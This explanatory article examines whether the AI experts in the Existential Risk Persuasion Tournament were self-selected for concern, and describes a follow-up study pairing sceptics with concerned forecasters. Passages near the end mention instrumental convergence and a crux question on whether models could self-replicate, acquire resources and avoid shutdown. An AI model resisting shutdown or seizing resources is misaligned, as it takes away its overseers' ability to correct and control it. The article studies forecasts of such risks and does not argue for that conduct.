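# Were the AI Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament Self-Selected for Concern?

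## Who took part in the tournament and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions settled within about two years. They estimated how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and from what cause. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

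The 3% median may not represent the views of AI experts in general, because the experts in the tournament volunteered and many had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many people in EA prioritize existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. If people who already worried about AI were more likely to sign up, the median would be too high for the field as a whole. Statisticians call it self-selection when people who choose to take part differ from those who do not in ways related to their answers.

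The objection can mean that the sample was unrepresentative, that a representative sample would have given a lower number, or that the true risk is lower than 3%. An unrepresentative sample may still give the same number as a representative one. A whole profession can also be wrong about a risk, so a lower number from a representative sample would not necessarily mean that the true risk is lower.

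### How the tournament worked

In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier research identified the superforecasters, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at FRI, applied for a grant to run the tournament. Karger described its origins and design in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice*, and people were citing them widely. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group's views on the same risks, using the same definitions. They wanted to produce reference forecasts that others could cite and dispute.

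They also had questions about forecasting itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Tournaments normally pay people for being right once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for forecasts about 2100.

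Every participant answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions on such matters as spending on the largest AI training run. The work went through four stages:

1. Participants gave their own forecasts in private, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and could revise.
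3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, where the two kinds of participant argued with each other and could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

At each stage participants also wrote out their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

FRI paid for three things, including accuracy on short-run questions and persuasion. For the short-run questions, it held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. In the best-known example, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* has an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.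 For persuasion, teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

For the long-run questions, FRI instead asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and paid them for getting close, a method known as reciprocal scoring. Karger and co-workers had tested it on 1,500 members of the public, who forecast questions that would be answered soon. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for accuracy against the real outcome, and a third were paid for matching a group of superforecasters. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from short-run questions.

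FRI also asked participants for their own estimates of the long-run risks, but did not pay them for these answers. The 3% and the 0.38% are medians of these unpaid estimates. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote a post on the AI results with FRI, lists incentives among the features that set the XPT apart from earlier expert surveys. On the extinction question, however, the incentive applied to guesses about other people's answers, so it could affect participants' own estimates only indirectly.

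### How FRI found and chose its experts

FRI contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant academic departments, and research labs in universities and companies. It also advertised through blogs and Twitter, and some of the experts came through a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Karger and colleagues asked people in their professional networks to pass on the invitation. Applicants could see the subject in advance because the sign-up page, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* by Phil Tetlock's research team, described a project on "potential predictors of existential risk" that would team experts with superforecasters.

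About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently reviewed the applicants' publication records and work histories to judge who was an expert and in what field. When they disagreed, a third analyst decided after a group discussion. FRI offered places to the applicants with the most expertise, and aimed to make the number of experts in each field roughly proportional to the number of questions about it. AI had the most questions, so it got the most experts.

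| Field of expertise | Experts |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 32 |
| Long-run risks to humanity in general | 15 |
| Biological risk | 12 |
| Nuclear risk | 12 |
| Climate change | 9 |
| Total | 80 |

In the XPT, a "domain expert" is a participant whom the analysts placed in the field a question is about, so the domain experts for the AI questions are the 32 in the first row. The 80 experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks.

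The screening determined which applicants counted as experts, but it could not correct for who had applied. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the result was "in many ways a convenience sample", meaning a group of people whom researchers could reach and who were willing to take part, rather than a random draw from a defined population. The participants were willing to spend four months debating existential risk, and Karger did not claim that they represented experts in general.

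The case for self-selection rests largely on participants' answers to two survey questions. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours (about five full working weeks) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

These percentages cover all 80 experts, though critics often apply them to the AI experts alone. If everyone answered the survey, 42% is about 34 people. They could all be among the 48 experts who specialised in something other than AI, or they could include all 32 AI experts, though neither extreme is likely. If all 15 generalists, who study existential risk for a living, had been to a meetup, the share among the other 65 experts would be about 29%. Attendance is also a loose marker, since it counts someone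 who went once out of curiosity the same as someone who runs the local group.

Funding is another link to the same circles, although the documented link is to later work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, funded FRI's follow-up study of AI risk. The XPT's own funders worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, so FRI kept the AI questions in the main tournament but left those on engineered and natural pathogens for a separate survey afterwards.

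### The forecasts on AI

FRI asked about two outcomes. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Ord's estimates cannot be compared directly with the XPT's because they concern "existential catastrophe", which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Hadshar gives the following medians and the number of people who contributed to each.

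| Outcome caused by AI | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

FRI's material contains two errors that have confused readers. Hadshar's post and the index page of the same series, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both swap the numbers of participants, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The table shows answers from 88 superforecasters, so more than 80 must have taken part. At one point in the podcast interview, Karger also mistakenly gives 6% and 1% as the two groups' figures for extinction from AI, after correctly giving 3% and 0.38% earlier. The 6% and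 1% are the medians for extinction from all causes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) confirms. The medians for catastrophe from all causes were 20% and 9%.

The mix-up is easy to make because the AI experts also began at 6%. In the first, private round, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 6%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.5%. By the end, the experts had halved their median to about 3%. The gap shrank from about 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still roughly eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger was reluctant to read much into the change. It would be statistically significant by a conventional test if the forecasts were independent, but participants had been talking to one another for months, and the news of the time may have moved the experts as much as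 any argument did. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side materially moved the other. Even so, the 6% is the better figure for judging whether the AI experts arrived with inflated fears, since the 3% came after months of exposure to sceptical superforecasters.

Twenty-nine people is a small sample for a claim about a profession. About half of all the experts dropped out, so the 29 probably include some whose last forecast dates from before the end. The median is the fifteenth of the 29 answers when they are ranked from lowest to highest. If FRI had drawn the 29 at random from all AI experts, the range from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest would contain the median of the whole population about 98% of the time, and the range from the tenth-lowest to the tenth-highest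 about 94% of the time. The width of a 95% confidence interval for the 3% therefore depends on how far apart the middle answers were. A survey after the tournament suggests they were fairly spread out. Hadshar reports that the 21 AI experts who answered its question on extinction had a median tournament forecast of 2%, so leaving out the other eight lowered the median by a third.

This kind of confidence interval is also easy to misread. In the comments on FRI's announcement, one reader said the intervals for extinction from all causes looked narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another replied that they describe uncertainty about what the median member of each group would forecast, not how unsure each forecaster was. Calculating them also assumes a random sample, which this was not, so even a narrow interval around the 3% could not show whether the participants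 were representative.

FRI looked separately at the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers. Among the AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below that of the superforecasters as a whole. This is much lower than the median for all the AI experts, but the group had only five people. The measure also favours moderate views to some extent. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

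The experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, of the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Both groups expected AI to advance a long way. The median dates for an advanced system, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined by a long list of capabilities, were 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The groups disagreed about what would follow, with AI experts giving a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 and superforecasters giving 2% to 3%. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI later scored the 38 shorter-run questions with known outcomes and found the two groups about equally accurate.

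Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Karger thought this might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, or a belief that AI will make the other dangers worse, but did not think the data could distinguish either explanation from plain optimism or pessimism.

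## How selection could have raised the experts' estimate, and the replies

Readers raised the objection in July 2023, soon after FRI published the results. One commenter on the EA Forum pointed to the gap in attendance at EA meetups, and another comment concluded that the median for all AI experts was probably lower because the tournament relied on volunteers.

Another version of the objection does not depend on EA. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader argued that joining was a more unusual decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already took forecasting tournaments seriously. Experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably especially open to odd ideas, and may also be more willing to accept that AI could cause extinction. If so, FRI could have got a high estimate even from experts who had never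 heard of EA.

FRI acknowledges in an appendix to its report that the people who signed up "cannot be claimed to be a representative" group of experts in their fields. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "who were your experts?" was a very good criticism and that recruitment had been "somewhat ad hoc". He would have liked to start with, say, 2,000 people chosen by a stated rule, and then sample from them. In a post written with FRI about its next steps, Avital Morris listed five topics for future research, but how to draw a better sample of experts was not one of them.

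What remains in dispute is how far selection moved the median, and in which direction.

### Entering the field and hearing of the tournament

People who think AI could kill everyone have a reason to work on preventing it, so safety researchers are likely to be more worried than other people who know as much about AI. One EA Forum commenter added that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the danger being large. Others replied that AI developers have a similar interest in playing the danger down. They also said that forecasters who took the risk seriously might already have moved into safety research, which would lower the superforecasters' median.

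The direction of this effect therefore depends on which parts of the field the 32 AI experts came from. People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid working for companies that build it, so a sample with many company engineers could produce lower estimates. FRI has kept participants' employers and roles confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many were safety researchers.

The 15 generalists in existential risk, who had made the subject their career, provide some evidence. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an article that charts the XPT forecasts, reports that their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75%, the highest of any group. Still, that is much closer to the AI experts' 3% than either figure is to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

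The advertising almost certainly favoured people already interested in existential risk. *Open Thread 222* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many EA readers, said that Tetlock's team wanted people "familiar with x-risk". The invitation on the EA Forum asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". It carried endorsements from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the EA movement, and Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy. AI researchers who read neither site could still have heard about the tournament through a university department or a company lab, since FRI also contacted those. The report's description of the experts does not give the number recruited through each route.

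FRI has come close to conceding this point. When a reader asked about the biological-risk experts, its team replied that several recruitment channels had been close to EA or directly related to existential risk. The team expected these experts to be more concerned about catastrophe than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference. It also edited its post to say that the group was unlikely to be representative. FRI recruited the AI experts in the same campaign, so the same probably applies to them.

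### Volunteering for months of work

The invitation asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The money may have attracted some people with little interest in the subject, in which case opinions about it would have had less effect on who joined. But the money would have appealed more to a graduate student than to a senior researcher at an AI company, and Karger acknowledged that the experts may have been younger than readers usually picture. It is unclear whether younger experts would give higher or lower estimates.

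The reader who made the argument about openness also proposed ways to test it. FRI could give participants a standard personality questionnaire and see whether the experts, especially the most worried ones, scored higher on openness. The reader expected worried participants to score higher on neuroticism too, since that trait includes a sense that the world is dangerous. FRI could also invite academics in unrelated fields, whose time is worth about as much, and see whether those who accept also give high estimates. Without such data, the argument is a plausible guess. The reader's main evidence is the experts' high dropout rate, which has other explanations.

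Karger suggested that volunteering may have pushed the estimate down instead. The experts most worried about AI may have skipped a 50-hour forecasting exercise because they wanted to spend the time reducing the risk. This is possible, but Karger gave no examples. Such work did not keep everyone away, since many of the experts who joined were already doing a good deal of it.

He also recalled three superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. He took this as a sign that those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Adding three low answers to the 88 would move the median down by only one and a half places in the ranking, but others may have declined without explaining why. AI experts who dismissed the risks had the same reason to stay away, and if they did, the experts' median is too high as well. His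 recollection therefore supports the critics at least as much as it supports FRI.

### Passing the screening and staying to the end

How the screening affected the median depends on what FRI's analysts counted as expertise. They would have favoured conventional academics if they gave weight to a long publication record, and people who worry about existential risk if they gave weight to work on that subject. FRI asked for applicants' views on existential risk on the application form, so it may be able to compare the applicants it accepted with those it turned away.

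The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two anonymous reviews of the XPT report in 2024: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, dated 29 July, and *Evaluation 2*, dated 1 August. It later had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compare the original report with the journal version in *Deep Analysis*, which is labelled as unverified. *Deep Analysis* quotes The Unjournal's summary of the reviews, whose questions include whether the choice of "experts" was reasonable and whether FRI had adequately considered bias from dropout. Claude found that the journal version described the selection of experts the same way and discussed dropout less. *Deep Analysis* also quotes The Unjournal as saying that the XPT's authors had not replied in writing.

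Dropout was much higher among the experts. According to a footnote in the journal version, which *Deep Analysis* quotes, 39 experts and 72 superforecasters completed all four stages. That means 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The commenter who made the openness argument thought that many experts had second thoughts about an odd commitment and backed out, so those who remained were the most comfortable with it. Participants who replied to the announcement gave more ordinary reasons for losing interest. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and felt no connection to a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". People could have these complaints whatever they thought about AI. Another participant, however, had kept going partly because they believed the world needs more forecasting, a belief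 that may be more common among people in EA.

Karger replied that dropout was a serious problem for measuring persuasion but not for the overall estimates, because people had given independent forecasts before they left and those who stayed did not change their minds much. The first of these reasons is convincing. According to the footnote, FRI also included the forecasts of people who left in the relevant analyses. Of the 32 AI experts, 29 contributed to the 3% figure, and even if the other three had all given very low answers, the median would have moved down by only one and a half places.

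The second part is harder to reconcile with the results, because the AI experts' median halved during the tournament. In a group this small, the median can fall that much when a few people near the middle lower their forecasts and most people don't change theirs, so Karger may still be right about the typical participant. But if the experts who left early would also have lowered their forecasts, the final median is somewhat too high.

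### How much reweighting could change the median

If EA-connected experts are overrepresented and give higher estimates, one remedy is to give their answers less weight. The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Twenty AI experts estimate the chance of extinction from AI:

- Eight with EA connections answer 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 30%.
- Twelve without them answer 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10%.

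The median of all 20 answers is 3%. Suppose, though, that only 5% of AI experts in the whole field have EA connections, rather than the 40% in this sample. Let *s* be the connected share of the field, and let *C*(*m*) and *U*(*m*) be the proportions of connected and unconnected experts who answer *m* or less. The reweighted median is the smallest *m* for which

*s* × *C*(*m*) + (1 − *s*) × *U*(*m*) ≥ 0.5.

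With *s* at 0.05, an *m* of 0.5% gives 0.95 × 5/12, or about 0.40, which is below one half. An *m* of 1% gives 0.95 × 8/12, or about 0.63, so the median is 1%. Any *s* up to 0.25 gives the same median. Reweighting cuts the estimate by two thirds, but it is still more than twice the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The method assumes that unconnected experts who volunteered think like unconnected experts who did not. If the volunteers joined because they were worried, or because they were unusually open to strange ideas, 1% is still too high for the field, and adjusting for EA connections cannot correct it.

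To do this with the real forecasts, someone would need to split them by EA attendance or by hours spent on existential risk. Neither FRI's announcement nor the journal paper's abstract gives such a split. The critics on the EA Forum cited the attendance figures but did not show that attendees gave higher estimates. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal version came with a public replication package. If the package links survey answers to forecasts, anyone could do the calculation.

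The nuclear forecasts offer an indirect check on whether EA views explain the AI experts' high estimates. A reader of the announcement worked out that the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100, 0.55%, was about 7.4 times the superforecasters'. For AI, the ratio was about eight. People in EA tend to think nuclear war is unlikely to end humanity, and Ord put the existential risk from it over roughly the next century at only 0.1%. If EA views explained the experts' high numbers, the nuclear experts should have been closer to the superforecasters. The similar ratios fit better with a tendency for specialists to see their own subject as dangerous, or for the most worried specialists in any field to sign up. With only 12 nuclear experts, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that critics may have focused too much on EA and too little on which experts chose to take part.

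### Whether agreement with earlier surveys helps

Karger said he was not very concerned about selection among the experts because their estimates were so similar to those in earlier studies. But those studies also relied on volunteers, so they may have had the same bias. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of published AI researchers, only 17% of those invited took part. One EA Forum commenter expected that the median estimate would have been lower if the other 83% had answered.

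Unlike the XPT, AI Impacts began with a list of researchers who had published in the field, a difference Karger acknowledged. If a survey that did not recruit through EA produces a similar number, EA recruitment becomes a less likely explanation for the XPT's result. The survey's estimate could still be too high if worried researchers are more willing to answer questions about extinction.

FRI also showed participants a list of previous estimates, so the XPT forecasts were not independent of the earlier ones. Four of the seven estimates on the list were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The critic who cited the meetup figures suspected that the experts had stayed close to these numbers. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into the structure of a published forecast by Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk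 into a chain of conditional probabilities.

The list may also have lowered some answers. Another participant, who gave a 22% chance of extinction from AI, thought people had treated 10% as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to go above it. A group that has seen earlier estimates may agree with them partly because it saw them, so the match is weaker support than Karger suggested.

### Selection, learning and accuracy

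EA connections and high estimates could go together because worried people join EA, or because people become worried after studying the arguments they meet there. If they were worried first, including many of them in a sample mostly adds more of the same opinion. If they became worried through study, they may know more than their colleagues, and giving them less weight would throw away information. They could also have reached a wrong conclusion, particularly if they heard mainly one side.

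Asking people once whether they have attended a meetup cannot show whether their concern came before or after they attended. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said that most of the experts already held considered views on these topics, which fits either explanation. Recording people's estimates before they encounter the arguments, or choosing at random who studies the arguments, would be more informative.

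The tournament was a rough version of such a test. Superforecasters had access to the experts' arguments for months, and their median for extinction from AI fell slightly. This is some evidence against the idea that anyone who hears the arguments becomes worried. But one superforecaster complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and could not get sceptical teammates to look closely enough at recent AI progress to understand the disagreement. Many of the sceptics may never have studied the arguments the way the worried experts had.

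Even if selection explains the whole difference between the XPT experts and their profession, their 3% estimate could still be right. Some experts may have volunteered because they had seen evidence of danger. To conclude that the estimate is too high, critics also need to show that the typical AI expert is closer to the truth, which is not obvious because many AI researchers may have thought little about extinction. One EA Forum commenter argued that extinction would require humanity to lose some kind of struggle with AI, so the question is partly about geopolitics, where expertise in software does not help much.

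Two critics made a more basic complaint. Shendruk (2026) dismissed combining such forecasts as "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questioned whether exchanging such estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. Both complaints would apply equally to a random sample of AI experts. They would also apply to the superforecasters' 0.38%, so they give no reason to prefer a lower number to a higher one.

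The XPT's results give mixed evidence on whether to trust the worried participants less. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the short-run questions, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. But Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term. They thought this pattern was consistent with people seeking evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. If they are right, the highest estimates deserve some suspicion regardless of how FRI recruited the forecasters.

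## The follow-up study that paired concerned experts with sceptics

The EA objection implies that the XPT's AI experts were too worried, but some readers complained that too few participants understood the case for worrying. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that this might include the AI experts if they were, for example, people who make robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted to having been unprepared to explain to doubters why recent AI progress mattered. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes both writers and describes a follow-up study that FRI designed partly to test such criticisms.

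If Alexander was right, the superforecasters' 0.38% may have come from unfamiliarity with the subject, and even the experts' 3% could be lower than well-informed experts would give. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that EA members dominated the sample, since people who go to EA meetups have probably heard the arguments. But a group of 32 AI experts could include both newcomers and people with long-held fears. McCluskey's impression is weak evidence about the experts' knowledge, because anonymous usernames could have hidden the well-published AI researchers in the group.

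### How FRI chose and prepared the two groups

The follow-up ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposing views agree on methods and look together for evidence that would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

The sceptics came from the XPT, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI picked people who had impressed its staff or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate.

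For the concerned group, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted people likely to give a figure above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI. FRI's summary describes the group as domain experts referred by Open Philanthropy staff and the broader EA community.

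The study therefore cannot show what a typical AI expert thinks. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, and it drew one side from the same networks that critics of the XPT complain about. The concerned group's starting median was 25%, far above the XPT experts' 3%. Because FRI had looked for people with high estimates, this gap is only weak evidence that the XPT recruited a less alarmed set of people, and it reveals little about EA-connected researchers in general.

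The outcome was also broader than extinction. Participants forecast "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse beginning before 2100. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

FRI paid participants by the hour for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. FRI asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other material that its staff recommended. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's research agency ARIA.

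Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, and the two groups also argued on an online forum.

### How far the forecasts moved

Rosenberg and colleagues give these figures for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

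| Group | Stage | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's final forecasts, listed individually in the report's appendix, average 23.4%, slightly below the figure in the report's main table.

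Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take AI risk seriously. These three participants account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell, so most of the drop came from reactions to the news. One of them, who went from 60% to 30%, accounts for more than half of the total.

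Of the other three, one gave more weight to futures in which AI takes control without wiping people out, partly because of the forum discussions. Another had found evidence that early humans were less to blame for the extinction of related species than they had assumed. The third gave no reason.

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI systems had growing control over people but were not yet clearly superior. Another raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid being shut down. This sceptic later decided that regulation might stall AI development, and finished at 2%, down from 3% at the start.

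*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a journal version, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, which is on Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton School faculty page, covers two studies and states more bluntly than the 2024 report did that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates. The abstract leaves open whether other samples of experts would behave the same way.

### Whether the two sides had failed to understand each other

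FRI considered four explanations for the gap:

- The groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They had different expectations for the longer term.
- They had different general outlooks that went beyond AI.

To test the groups' understanding, FRI asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched well. Concerned participants reported that the sceptics thought extinction would take many separate steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics reported that the concerned group thought AI was progressing rapidly, that developers had little incentive to be careful, and that no one knew how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend.

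Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against poor engagement in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can list an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them. FRI also had no comparison group that spent less time on the discussions.

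The study is most convincing as a reply to Alexander's complaint about the superforecasters. The sceptics' median estimate hardly moved after they had read the case for concern, questioned specialists and worked for a median of 80 hours. The study is much less informative about his suggestion that some AI experts did not know the arguments, because only two of the sceptics were domain experts.

One version of the self-selection objection is that experts in EA circles are worried because they rarely talk to thoughtful sceptics. If so, such conversations ought to reassure them. The study's concerned group had two months of these conversations and attributed very little of its change of mind to them. But FRI had chosen people who could present the concerned view well, and they probably had firmer opinions than the average EA-connected researcher. They also spent less than half as much time on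 the project as the sceptics, and FRI did not give them an equivalent reading list of sceptical work.

Small changes are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had designed studies to test competing predictions, whereas FRI's participants were arguing about future events.

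### How FRI scored a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI also considered suggestions from a sister project described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Researchers on that project had interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions about AI risk.

FRI turned the most promising ideas into questions that would have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event (*C*) would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe (*U*) if it did. These two numbers and their overall estimate of *U* determine the chance of catastrophe if the event does not happen.

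A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind, and to change it by a lot. FRI combined these two requirements in a measure called value of information:

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

Here D measures the distance between a revised estimate *q* and an original estimate *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

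FRI used logarithms to give weight to proportional changes, because it considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. It then compared each score with the highest possible score, which would come from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

In FRI's example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. By the formula, this question has about 5% of the maximum value. By a simpler measure, the average change in the estimate, it has 20%, because the question would move the estimate up or down by 7.5 percentage points on average, while learning the truth would move it by 37.5.

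The example is typical of the best questions. At least half the concerned participants had a question worth 5.3% or more of their maximum, and at least half the sceptics had one worth 9.5% or more. But these questions differed from person to person, and a question that is informative for one person may not bring two people closer together.

FRI therefore also measured how much each question would narrow the gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant in each of the 121 possible pairs. The best question was about METR, an organisation formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

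In the median pair, the sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The sceptic would barely move whether or not the evaluators find these abilities. The concerned participant would rise to 30.5% if they do, widening the gap to about 30.3 points, and fall to 19.4% if they don't, narrowing it to 19.2 points.

FRI combined the pair's probabilities for the event, 15% and 31.5%, into one of about 22%. From this it calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, because FRI's percentage comes from the logarithmic measure. By either method, the best question FRI found removes only about one point of the disagreement.

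Even that small reduction depends on giving some weight to the sceptic's view that the event is unlikely. If the event has the 31.5% probability that the concerned participant gives it, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. People with consistent beliefs cannot expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, because they should already have made any change they expect.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much any question could be expected to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%. FRI did not ask how people would respond to several surprising events together, so near-term developments as a whole may matter more than the score for any single question suggests.

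The answers were also unstable. FRI asked the concerned group twice how worried they would be if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first. Their median answer was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. They often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, although three had lowered their estimates because of political developments during the study.

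### Longer horizons and different starting points

The disagreement was much smaller over the next thousand years. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of at least half the world's population, or very low human well-being. The groups' median estimates were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
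| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, which can happen because a group's medians do not have to add up the way one person's probabilities do.

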